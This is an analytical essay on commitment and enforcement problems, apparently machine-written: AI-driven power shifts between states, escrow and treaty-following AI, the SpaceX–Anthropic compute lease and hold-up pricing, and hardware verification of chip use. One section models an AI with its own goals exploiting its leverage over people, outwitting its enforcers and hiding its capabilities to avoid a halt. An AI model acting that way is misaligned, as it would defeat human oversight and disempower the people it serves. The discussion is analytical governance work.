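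A later change in A's intentions can undo this. If there is a chance *p* that a restrained A turns aggressive and exploits its advantage, B expects to lose 100*p* by waiting and 20 by attacking, so it will wait only if *p* is 20% or less. But this calculation assumes that A's new leaders would exploit the advantage despite the penalty. If the penalty is large enough to deter the most aggressive leaders B can imagine, a change of government matters much less.

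### Why escrow may do better

Damage to a government's reputation is a weak penalty here. Voters may not punish leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gains from it, and other states may no longer have the power to retaliate. If the United States put a deposit in escrow instead, the deposit would have to be as large as any other penalty, but losing it wouldn't depend on what voters or foreign governments thought.

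An aggressive government could behave until it got its deposit back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest using chips as the deposit. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for as long as it liked, while the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Alternatively, the third party could return the deposit a fixed time after American AI reached an agreed level, giving rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

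The right size for a deposit is also hard to set. Losing a deposit that would hurt a country today may matter little once that country is much richer, so the deposit might have to grow over time or consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. Chips held abroad have the same weakness, because a country that later built ten times as many at home would hardly miss them. A very powerful country might also take its deposit back by force. To guard against this, the host could destroy the deposit as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so the attacker would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

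### Taking the option away

Patell and Guest use the term *foreclosure guarantee* for a step that makes exploiting the advantage very difficult or impossible. For example, the United States could build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to use them even when the government asks. A rival that was certain the United States had done this would need no further reassurance.

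It is hard to make anyone that certain. Users often get models to do things that developers tried to prevent. A rival would have to check every American system it knew about and be convinced there were no secret ones. Even a harmless research model might help invent a weapon that works without the model. A model that refuses to help with an attack might still help build a successor that doesn't refuse. Developers could try to make each generation insist on passing the guarantee to the next, but this would make it harder to correct an AI system whose goals turned out to be wrong.

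Weapons could have built-in limits too. An "active shield" could be designed to fire only after an enemy attack, but each side would favour criteria that it secretly knew how to fool. A limit on where a weapon works is simpler, because the weapon only has to detect its own location. Another design would lock important military assets automatically after a first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent, because a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

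Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such mechanisms today. It could start with weaker measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how models should behave, or giving Congress more say over first strikes. But a rival may take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons are coming.

### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

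In the example, B attacks if it sees more than a 20% chance that A will exploit its advantage. A rival with the same threshold would attack if it were sure that the United States would gain such an advantage and saw a 40% chance that the United States would use it. But a real rival might see only a 50% chance that the advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it first if it is. The overall chance that the United States gains the advantage first and uses it is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%, so the rival waits.

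The promise doesn't have to last forever either. A rival that expects to catch up in five years needs only five years of protection.

Some of this doubt may disappear as AI improves. If the rival became certain that the advantage was real and that the United States could gain it, its estimate of the danger would rise back to 40%. Measures that reassure a doubtful rival may therefore fail when they matter most, unless the United States has strengthened them by then.

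### AI systems as enforcers

Rival governments need these devices because they have no court above them. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay published online in July 2026, argues that capable AI systems could take on that role. Its title refers to the danger of war between a rising power and an established one. Citizens can rely on contracts because the state enforces them, and the American states created a common enforcer by forming a federal government. Rival powers have never trusted any institution with enough force to bind them all. AI systems might negotiate a settlement and then control the weapons that enforce it, under rules that neither side could change.

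In Powell's condition, an enforcer reduces what the rising side could secure by breaking the deal. The enforcer doesn't have to work every time. Suppose that when it works, the newer government gets only the $35 billion it could secure today, and when it fails, the government gets $60 billion. Agreement is then possible if the enforcer works just over half the time.

However, the essay acknowledges that faster change makes commitment problems worse. If the newer government could secure $90 billion next year, the enforcer would have to work about 78% of the time. The essay responds that higher stakes also put more pressure on both sides to negotiate. But the same pressure could lead the declining side to attack before anyone has built an enforcer it trusts.

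Verification may fail as well. Inspecting a model's weights does not show how it will behave, one side could sabotage a jointly trained model, and the tools for detecting sabotage need checking too. The essay argues that more capable AI systems could produce better evidence, for example by training a successor together, and that the parties would accept some remaining risk. This argument is more plausible for a dispute over money than for one in which a hidden flaw could end a country's independence.

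Even an effective enforcer would not guarantee a fair settlement. The terms would reflect who was strong when the parties signed, and if nobody could change the rules, leaders with bad aims could make their advantage permanent.

A less ambitious proposal would let each government keep its own systems, so no state would have to hand its weapons to a common enforcer. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose AI agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. But a government could replace these agents with others that ignored the treaty, so its rivals would need to know which agents it was using.

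### When the rising side is an AI

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between people and an AI with its own goals. If the AI doesn't care about people, it will leave them better off than they were before AI only while they have enough leverage. Suppose people need 20% of all resources to be as well off as before, and the AI could produce 90% as much without their help. Their help is then worth only 10% of the AI's output, so the AI would give them at most 10% of the resources in return. To get more than 20%, people would also have to be able to impose losses on the AI worth more than another 10% of its output.

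In Mohseni's two-period model, people can halt the development of more capable AI after the first period and keep their present terms. They will do so if they expect worse terms later, even when both sides could gain from continuing. A credible promise from the AI would avoid this loss, but it would have to bind a party that may later outwit whoever enforces it. The terms would also depend on who had leverage at the time. Mohseni therefore recommends building the means of commitment while people can still halt the transition.

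A rule that halts every highly capable AI would also give such an AI a reason to hide what it can do. Mohseni assumes that AI will depend on people less as it improves. The danger is smaller if people remain necessary. An AI that cared enough about people would also give them good terms without a promise.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, recommends capping AI capabilities, partly because they may grow in sudden jumps. A cap, like a limit on chip deliveries, would keep the stronger party's next gain in capability small enough for an agreement to survive it.

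### Reducing the shift or paying for it early

One way the two governments in Powell's example could save their partnership is to agree on smaller transfers, so that the newer one could secure no more than $47 billion next year. The newer government may want this too, because, as Fearon points out, a rising state may avoid an attack by limiting or giving away the sources of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make gains as well.

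Small transfers can still add up, so it matters what the supplier receives along the way. In the six-year example, the older partner stays only because it collects all the income while its position weakens.

Revocable access also reduces what the newer government could take with it if it left. Suppose that $15 billion of its $25 billion gain depends on rented chips that the older partner can switch off. If it left next year, it could secure only $45 billion. The discounted rise is then $7.75 billion, which is less than the surplus, so agreement is possible. If only $5 billion depends on the rented chips, and the rest comes from trained models and skills it can keep, the rise is $17.25 billion and agreement fails.

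The power to switch off the chips may strengthen the older partner too. If it could leave with $58 billion instead of $55 billion, the surplus would shrink to $7 billion, and even a rise of $7.75 billion would exceed it.

The newer government could also share its gains before power shifts. Its best credible offer was $43 billion, $12 billion less than the older partner needs. If it had $12 billion from another source, it could close the gap by paying that sum on signing. It would then keep $45 billion, $10 billion more than it would get from a break-up. It could borrow the $12 billion, but only from a lender that expected to be able to collect once the borrower had grown stronger.

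Early gains can also make a frightened rival more patient. In Patell and Guest's game, B tolerates a 20% chance of disaster when peace brings it no extra benefits. If peace brought it benefits worth 10, such as new medicines, B would tolerate about 27%.

Companies can promise future payments more easily, because courts will enforce those promises. But a contract protects a supplier only until it expires. A developer that has used rented compute to pay for its own data centres will negotiate the renewal from a stronger position. The supplier should therefore make sure the first contract is worth signing even if the developer never renews.

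## What is a supplier's promise worth if it can cancel at short notice?

At renewal, a developer that has outgrown its supplier can press for better terms, and so can a supplier whose customer relies on its machines. If the contract lets the supplier cancel at short notice, it doesn't have to wait for renewal. Economists call it hold-up when one side reopens the terms once the other depends on the deal.

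### How dependence moves the price

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses a printing press to illustrate the problem. Its owner installs it to serve one publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment to just above $3,500 and the owner will still accept. By installing the press, the owner put the $2,000 daily difference at risk.

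With compute, the customer is often the one at risk. The buyer in the cluster example valued a year's use at $10 billion, the owner could get $6 billion elsewhere, and the even-split price was $8 billion. If the buyer signs at that price and builds a product on the cluster, losing the machines would then cost it the original $10 billion plus $8 billion in lost customers and repeated work, or $18 billion in all. If the owner can cancel and offer a new contract, the even-split price rises to $12 billion, the midpoint between 18 and 6. The buyer will pay, although that is $2 billion more than the cluster was worth to it before it signed.

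A buyer that expects this will try not to become dependent, which is wasteful too. Suppose that adapting its software to the cluster would cost the buyer $1 billion and make the cluster worth $1.6 billion more to it. If the owner can reopen the price, it gets half of that gain. The buyer gets back only $0.8 billion, so it doesn't adapt its software.

The owner's dependence on the tenant brings the price back down. Suppose the owner has borrowed against the rent and would need months to find another tenant, so losing this one would leave it with $2 billion instead of $6 billion. The even-split price is then (18 + 2)/2 = $10 billion. If the lost rent also put the owner in breach of its loans, costing it another $4 billion, the price would return to $8 billion. Each extra $1 billion that either party would lose if the deal ended moves the price by $0.5 billion against that party.

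### What a contract price protects

Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, studied a buyer and seller who can always renegotiate, when a court can see whether they traded but not who refused. The agreed price still has some force, because it changes only if one party would prefer no trade to trading at that price. If the agreed price is $8 billion and the seller's alternative is worth $6 billion, a threat to stop supplying unless the price rises is not credible, because the seller would lose $2 billion by carrying it out. If the alternative rose to $9 billion, the buyer would have to pay $9 billion, but no more.

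Cancellation removes that protection, because the agreed price ends with the contract and the parties bargain again over everything the buyer stands to lose. So the period when neither side can cancel matters more to a dependent buyer than the contract's end date.

Notice helps if the buyer can use it to find a replacement. Suppose replacing the cluster takes *T* months, the $8 billion of disruption falls evenly over those months, and the owner has to give *n* months' notice. As long as *n* is no longer than *T*, the even-split price after cancellation is

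8 + 4(1 − *n*/*T*) billion dollars

If the buyer gets three months' notice and needs a year to find a replacement, the price is $11 billion. The price would be $10 billion if the buyer could move in six months, and the notice would protect it completely if it could move in three. A shortage of compute therefore makes a 90-day notice clause less protective, because the buyer needs longer to find other machines.

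### The SpaceX lease

The largest test of such a clause so far is Anthropic's lease from SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business and competes with Anthropic through its model Grok. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, but gave no price or term. SpaceX had to disclose both when it prepared to go public. According to its 20 May filing, which Willison quoted, the fee is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June, and either party can leave on 90 days' notice. The press reported the total, as in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

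Eight days later, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years. He described a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. According to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*, he promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but added that if compute became very tight, SpaceX "might need it back at some point".

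The next day, the US securities regulator, the SEC, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements themselves. A company must file any contract on which its business substantially depends. SpaceX answered on 1 June that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed" to other customers or used for its own models (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026). It also argued that it did not depend on a contract that either side could leave on 90 days' notice.

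On the same day, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added that neither party could give notice during the first three months. That guaranteed about six months in total, compared with nearly nine under a literal reading of Musk's post. Anthropic knew the real terms, but an outsider had better reason to trust the filing than Musk's post, because investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus.

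The deal had grown by 26 October, when Anthropic filed a registration statement that put its spending with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. The monthly fee would reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither side could give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. After those dates, the 90-day clause applied again.

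SpaceX thus gave up, for some months, a cancellation right that it had told the regulator it had negotiated. That is better evidence of its intentions than anything Musk posted, though it didn't make the supply much more secure. When Anthropic filed, the earliest possible exits were about five to eight months away, roughly as far off as in May, and Anthropic by then depended on SpaceX for much more.

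### The promised term and the guaranteed one

The headline figures hold only if neither party leaves the agreement early. The amount the parties can count on is the total of the payments due before either could be out.

Under the June terms, the guarantee ran from early May to early November. Four of those months were at the full fee of $1.25 billion a month, which comes to $5 billion. SpaceX did not disclose the reduced fee for May and June, but those two months can't have added more than $2.5 billion, so the guaranteed total was between $5 billion and $7.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, got only $3.8 billion because it counted 90 days from signing, which leaves out the initial three months.

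Under the October terms, the guaranteed payments depend on how the $3.1 billion a month divides between the two agreements. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) puts the earliest exits at the end of April and the end of June. If SpaceX delivers everything on time and the count starts on 1 December, those exits come after five and seven months. An even split would then guarantee 1.55 × 5 + 1.55 × 7 = $18.6 billion. The total would be about $15.5 billion if nearly all the money were in the agreement that can end first, and about $21.7 billion if nearly all were in the other. Cape Fear Advisors puts each exit about a month earlier, which lowers the bottom of the range to $12.4 billion.

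Google rents from SpaceX on similar terms. It agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 chips, and neither side could cancel until after 31 December 2026. If SpaceX did not supply the chips by 30 September, Google could, after a month's grace, leave or take fewer chips for a lower fee.

| Lease from SpaceX | Payments if it runs to the end | Payments before either side can be out |
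|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | About $45 billion | $5–7.5 billion |
| Google | About $30 billion | About $5.5 billion |
| Anthropic, October terms | Up to $120.5 billion | $12–22 billion from December 2026 |

In each case, the firm commitment is between a tenth and a fifth of the headline figure. Once the locked periods end, the Anthropic agreements promise only three months' supply at a time, in return for about $9.3 billion.

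### What it would cost SpaceX to go back on its word

SpaceX and Musk have made several statements about the lease, and they deserve different amounts of trust. The table runs from the cheapest to contradict to the most expensive:

| Statement | Cost to SpaceX of contradicting it |
|---|---|
| It might need the compute back (Musk on X) | None, since it can simply leave the lease running |
| It will give Anthropic a reasonable off-ramp (Musk on X) | Other tenants would trust it less |
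| It could easily redeploy the capacity (letter to the SEC) | Trouble with the regulator and investors, if it knew this was false |
| It will not cancel before January and March 2027 (contract) | A claim for breach, plus the lost rent |

The posts have almost nothing to back them up. The off-ramp promise is slightly more credible, because SpaceX wants more tenants and they will notice how it treats this one. But nobody has defined a reasonable off-ramp, and SpaceX could claim that 90 days is one.

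The letter to the SEC is more reliable than the posts, but it contains no promise to Anthropic. In it, SpaceX claims a good disagreement payoff, meaning that it could easily find another customer. This is worrying for Anthropic because, if so, SpaceX would lose little by cancelling. SpaceX also had a motive to make the claim, since admitting that it depended on the contracts would probably have forced it to publish them.

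Later figures suggest that SpaceX needs the rent more than the letter implied. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter. That is about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue, which Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Rises Overnight* puts at $7.6 billion. SpaceX has also arranged $40 billion of debt, mainly for chips that arrive in the first half of 2027, and it will need customers for them just as the notice periods open.

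SpaceX has little reason to take the machines back for Grok. In August, Musk temporarily renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to New York Times reporting summarised in IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. In 2025, before the lease, Colossus reportedly ran at less than half its capacity.

None of this refutes the letter. A company can get a third of its revenue from one tenant and still replace that tenant quickly if other customers are waiting. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* quotes SpaceX's finance chief as saying in October that new computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year at current prices. Prices that high suggest that other customers are waiting. Whether SpaceX needs Anthropic therefore depends on the market for computing capacity when either company gives notice.

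### Could SpaceX cancel and charge more?

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has suggested that if compute became even scarcer, SpaceX could use the clause to give Anthropic 90 days' notice and then double or triple the price, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic e SpaceX*. On the October terms, that would be $6.2 billion to $9.3 billion a month.

Dependence alone would produce such prices only if it were extreme. If another tenant would pay the present $3.1 billion a month, the even-split price doubles to $6.2 billion only if losing the machines would cost Anthropic $9.3 billion a month, and triples only if the loss would be $15.5 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or about $3.9 billion a month. It could lose more than its revenue, since customers who leave may not return, but probably not four times its revenue.

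In Palihapitiya's scenario, though, compute has become scarcer for everyone. If rivals would bid $6.2 billion for the same machines, Anthropic would have to pay that market price even if it could move out overnight. Hold-up would raise the price further only to the extent that moving was slow or costly. A longer notice period protects a tenant against hold-up but does little about a rise in the market price. The tenant needs a fixed price for a fixed term to protect against that.

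Anthropic could also use the clause to seek a lower price. It has arranged up to two gigawatts of capacity using AMD chips, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027, and about 400 megawatts from the data-centre company TeraWulf from late 2027. Suppose that by then it could replace SpaceX's machines for $2.5 billion a month, and SpaceX's next-best tenant would pay only $1 billion. Anthropic could give notice and ask for a new price. Splitting the difference evenly would give $1.75 billion a month, a little over half of what Anthropic pays now.

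Both sides have since acted as though they would not mind ending the contract. According to an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts, which circulated on X on 11 November, the SpaceX contract would not run beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to have the capacity back but expected the opposite. A week later he said Anthropic had told him it was "extremely likely" to keep renting and would most probably want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Anthropic has not announced an order for the additional capacity.

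These remarks are weak evidence. A tenant about to renegotiate wants its landlord to think it has other options, whatever it plans to do, and a landlord with billions of dollars of chips on the way wants investors to expect demand. A notice of cancellation or another extension of the locked periods would be much stronger evidence.

### The right to take compute back from a harmful AI

Some coverage of the lease described a second exit, a "kill switch" that Musk could use if he judged Anthropic's AI dangerous. The source is his reply on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, quoted in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026). The press release about the deal did not mention this right, and it is unclear whether the contract does. SpaceX's June description of the agreements mentioned the 90-day exit and that it might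 reallocate capacity to its own projects, but included no condition about harm.

The difference matters mainly while the lease is locked. Once SpaceX can cancel for any reason with 90 days' notice, a right to cancel over harm would only let it skip the notice. Before then, such a right would greatly weaken the guarantee, especially if SpaceX could decide what counts as harm. Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil" in February, three months before leasing it the data centre. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of still existing in two years. He attributed the doubt less to the provision than to Musk, who would apply it.

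If the right exists only in the post, SpaceX could not rely on it to break the contract. Anthropic could then learn something from the post about how Musk might explain a cancellation, but little about when one would come.

### What a firmer promise costs

Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much harder to leave than its SpaceX lease. Reuters reported in September that about 80% of Anthropic's planned $518 billion of compute spending, or about $414 billion, was locked in this way, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. These suppliers can't use a 90-day notice to reopen the price, but Anthropic can't leave if demand falls or better chips appear. The SpaceX lease gives Anthropic some capacity it can drop, in exchange for letting SpaceX cancel too.

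SpaceX made a firmer commitment to Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, than to Anthropic. In April 2026 it agreed to supply Cursor with compute and took an option to buy the company for $60 billion. If SpaceX ended the option agreement, it would owe Cursor $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for deferred services. Cursor could plan around SpaceX's chips knowing it would receive that money if SpaceX changed its mind. SpaceX later signed a merger agreement. Anthropic would receive no comparable payment, since SpaceX told the SEC that either party could use the 90-day exit "without adverse contractual consequences".

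Long contracts can also produce hold-up when circumstances change. Klein and his co-authors' best-known case is General Motors, which agreed in 1919 to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. Demand for closed cars then rose far more than either company had expected. By their account, Fisher profited from a price formula that no longer made sense and refused to build plants next to GM's, until GM bought the whole company in 1926. Ronald Coase and other economists later examined the records and disputed that Fisher had held GM up at all. Whether or not Fisher did, a tenant locked into today's price per chip for ten years could end up paying several times the market rate.

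### How people react when the price is left open

The theory so far assumes that people care only about money. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested what happens when people also care about what the contract led them to expect. Buyers in their experiment chose between a fixed price and a price range. The seller's cost was usually 20 but had a one-in-five chance of being 80. With a range, the buyer picked the final price after both sides learned the cost. The fixed price could not go above 75, so there was no trade when the cost was 80. The range allowed trade at either cost, so it should have been the better contract.

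After learning the price, the seller could deliver normal or low quality. Low quality cut the good's value to the buyer from 140 to 100 and cost the seller slightly more to provide, so a purely self-interested seller would never choose it. Sellers chose it only about 6% of the time under fixed prices, but at least a quarter of the time under flexible prices, apparently to punish buyers who had picked a price near the bottom of the range. Buyers chose the fixed price about half the time, even though it meant losing some trades.

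In a 2015 paper, Björn Bartling and Klaus Schmidt compared sellers who were renegotiating an existing contract with sellers in the same bargaining position who had never had one. Those with a contract asked for markups about 45% lower, and buyers were more likely to reject a given markup when it broke an earlier agreement. But the researchers did not find these effects when market conditions had changed for reasons outside the parties' control.

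Students trading for small sums face very different pressures from the parties to a $3.1 billion monthly lease, whose boards and shareholders would press them to take the money. Still, the experiments suggest that a supplier would meet more resistance if it raised the price because its customer could not leave than if it cited a shortage everyone could see. A customer that felt cheated could respond in ways no contract covers, such as placing its next 10 gigawatts elsewhere.

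## Can a limit on compute or access be checked and enforced?

A supplier may never learn that a customer has resold its chips or used a model for a purpose the customer had promised to avoid, whereas a customer notices a price increase at once. The credibility of the customer's promise therefore depends on how likely someone is to notice a breach, prove it and act on it.

### When breaking a promise doesn't pay

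Let *G* be what a party gains by breaking its promise, and *d* the detection probability, the chance that someone notices the breach and can show it. Let *F* be the penalty and *R* the value of the relationship that the party would lose. If the party cares only about its own gains, it keeps the promise as long as

*G* ≤ *d*(*F* + *R*)

Suppose a customer rents a cluster to serve users and promises not to train new models on it. Breaking the promise would gain it $2 billion, but if caught it would pay a $0.5 billion penalty and lose future dealings with the provider worth $6 billion. These losses deter it only if the chance of detection exceeds 2/6.5, or about 31%. Without future dealings to lose, even certain detection would not deter it, because the penalty is smaller than the gain.

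The provider needs a higher detection probability as a lease nears its end, because future dealings are worth less. It needs 57% when those dealings are worth $3 billion and 100% when they are worth $1.5 billion.

Early detection also helps by reducing the gain from a breach. If the $2 billion comes in evenly over a year and a check after three months would stop the breach, a customer that fails the check keeps only $0.5 billion. The check then needs to catch just 25% of breaches.

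### What a cheat stands to lose

The simplest penalty is a sum of money that a court can award. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum set in the contract if it is far above any reasonable estimate of the harm, and a breach of a use limit may barely harm the provider. If a customer uses a model for illegal surveillance, most of the harm falls on the people being watched, who aren't parties to the contract. Governments can impose fines far larger than the penalties a contract can set, but only for breaking a law.

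A party can also hand over something that it will lose if it breaks its word. In 1983, the economist Oliver Williamson compared such assets to the hostages that rulers once exchanged to secure peace. The best hostage is worth a lot to the party that gives it but little to the party that holds it. Williamson wrote that a king who loves his two daughters equally should therefore send the plainer one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

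Cash is a poor hostage, or security against a breach, because the party holding it can gain by alleging one. A provider that holds a customer's $500 million deposit has a $500 million incentive to do so. It would have less incentive if the customer had instead pledged machinery built around its own software that nobody else could use. A neutral escrow agent also removes the provider's incentive, but someone must then decide whether a breach took place.

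The deposit may also need to grow as the lease runs down. To keep the required detection probability at 31%, the deposit and the remaining value of the relationship have to add up to $6.5 billion, so a deposit that starts at $0.5 billion would have to reach $6.5 billion by the last day of the lease. If the customer could have earned 5% a year on its money, keeping $6.5 billion in escrow would cost it $325 million a year.

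Often a customer keeps to a limit mainly because a breach could end a relationship it benefits from. The economist Jonathan Levin's 2003 model describes agreements that no court enforces and that last only because both sides gain from continuing. Those future gains limit what either side can credibly promise. Suppose the customer gains about $0.67 billion a year from its provider, and values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain today. All its future gains are then worth $6 billion, the figure in the example. If it values next year's gain at only 80%, perhaps because its lease could end at short notice, they are worth $2.7 billion, and the provider needs to catch 63% of breaches instead of 31%.

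This total includes only gains that the customer could not get from another provider. Customers are therefore more careful about breaking limits when compute is scarce than when it is plentiful.

### Would anyone punish a breach?

Ending a lease also hurts the provider, which loses a customer. A customer that knows this may expect to get away with a breach even if the provider can prove it. If the customer thinks the provider would act on only half of the breaches it could prove, the detection probability required to deter a breach doubles to about 62%.

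Levin's model suggests that the two sides can avoid this problem by continuing to deal with each other after a breach, on terms that are worse for the side that cheated. In the example, leaving would cost the customer $6 billion, so it would rather pay an extra $3 billion and stay. The provider then profits from punishing the breach, which makes its threat believable.

The extra payment also gives the provider a reason to accuse an honest customer, which would be another form of hold-up. An outside auditor or arbitrator can guard against this if the contract ties the payment to their finding rather than to the provider's word.

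### From counting chips to judging their use

How likely a breach is to come to light depends heavily on what the agreement limits. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 ways to monitor chips, verify claims about them or enforce rules on them, and rated how close each is to working. Methods in the top tier exist as functional prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no basic research, those that need research have no working prototype, and the rest are only concepts. Some of the ratings are:

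| What a partner wants to know | How it could check | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are at a declared site | Inspection in person | Deployable now |
| Which countries chips pass through | Analysis of trade data | Deployable now |
| Roughly where a chip is | Timed signals to trusted servers | Near-term |
| Whether a cluster is training AI | Power use, network traffic and chip activity | Deployable now if the operator cooperates |
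| How much computing went into a model | Meters on the chips | Needs research |
| How a developer trained a model | Records that an inspector can replay | Needs research |
| Whether several governments approved a training run | Shared cryptographic keys | Speculative |

Counting chips needs no new technology, and an inspector does not have to visit every site. Suppose a buyer declares 100,000 chips at ten sites but has secretly moved some of them from one site. An inspector who visits three sites without warning has a 30% chance of finding the shortfall, just under what the earlier example required. A fourth visit raises the chance to 40%. If chips are missing from two sites, three visits give a 53% chance.

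Checking a chip's location could also be cheap. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

It is harder to find out what the chips are doing. Software that analyzes power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

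Even software that is 95% accurate produces many false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose a customer runs 1,000 jobs on the cluster, ten of them break its promise not to train models, and the software misclassifies 5% of both forbidden and permitted jobs. It will flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about 50 of the permitted ones, so only about 16% of its alarms will be real. A provider that ended a $6 billion relationship at the first alarm would usually be punishing the customer for a permitted job, so it should treat an alarm as a reason to inspect.

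Limits on the total computing used to train a model are even harder to check, although lawmakers already use such limits. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but Ansari found that the Act relies on the developers' own figures. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has counters that could help, but their designers meant them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

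Limits on use are the hardest to check, because a permitted computation can be identical to a forbidden one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of chips that search a computer system for security flaws. The computation does not show whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them. Cloud companies can ask customers to state their purpose when they sign up, a measure that Ansari rates as near-term, but someone has to verify those statements too.

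If a provider could detect only 5% of breaches of a use limit, the penalty in the earlier example would have to be $34 billion instead of $0.5 billion. Anthropic was in an even weaker position with the military version of Claude because it could not see the prompts. Petrie and colleagues suggest adding evidence from outside the chips, such as site visits, financial intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers, who can reveal a project's purpose, which meters cannot measure.

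None of these methods has to be perfect. Ansari argues that against companies and armed or criminal groups, the protection on chips needs to make cheating more expensive than complying. Against a government with its own laboratories, a more realistic aim is for tampering to leave traces that an inspector can find later. Nuclear site inspectors work to a similar standard.

### Chips that nobody declared

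A cloud company knows where its own machines are, but a government that has agreed with a rival to limit AI training must also account for chips the rival may never have declared.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of enforcing a compute agreement into three tasks: watching declared chips, making sure new chips go only to declared sites, and finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for international agreements and found that the search for hidden chips would fail first if dangerous AI came to require less computing power.

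Inspectors can watch every declared chip, whether a dangerous project needs a thousand chips or a million. If they are in doubt, they can have the power to the whole site cut. New chips are also fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines that print their finest features.

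Small hidden sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more places to search. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI traced about 78% of the world's leading AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15%. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably find more.

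Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the search for hidden chips only has to succeed once, because no hidden stock can grow if every new chip goes to a declared site from then on. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, and a government may still refuse inspectors for political reasons.

The opportunity to track new chips may also pass. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and Ansari warns that tracking will become much harder if more countries learn to make advanced chips. If an agreement starts late, inspectors would have to find more hidden chips with less help from manufacturers.

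### Chips that hold their owner to a promise

Petrie and colleagues propose building enforcement into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could sign statements about the chip's work, for example that it had contributed no more than a certain amount of computing to a model. Processors in a data centre could combine their records into one statement for the whole site, so a rival could check the total without learning how the model works. If anyone opened the enclosure, it would erase the signing keys, and the chip could no longer issue trusted statements.

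The owner could also use the processor to bind itself. Suppose two governments each want to promise not to train a model above a certain size. Each loads that rule onto its own chips for one year and cannot remove it before the year ends. Each can also verify from the other's chips that the rule is in force. For that year, neither has to rely on the other's willingness to keep its promise, at least on those chips.

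The obvious time to cheat is the day the rule expires. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that both sides promise to renew early. If they agree to renew three months before the end, a government that doesn't renew by then warns its rival while its own chips are still restricted. The rival then has three months to negotiate or prepare to let its own commitment lapse.

Neither side may want to restrict its chips first. They can get around this by taking turns, each restricting a small share of its chips at a time. If each step covers a tenth of the chips, the government that starts risks having a tenth of its capacity restricted while the other side has restricted nothing.

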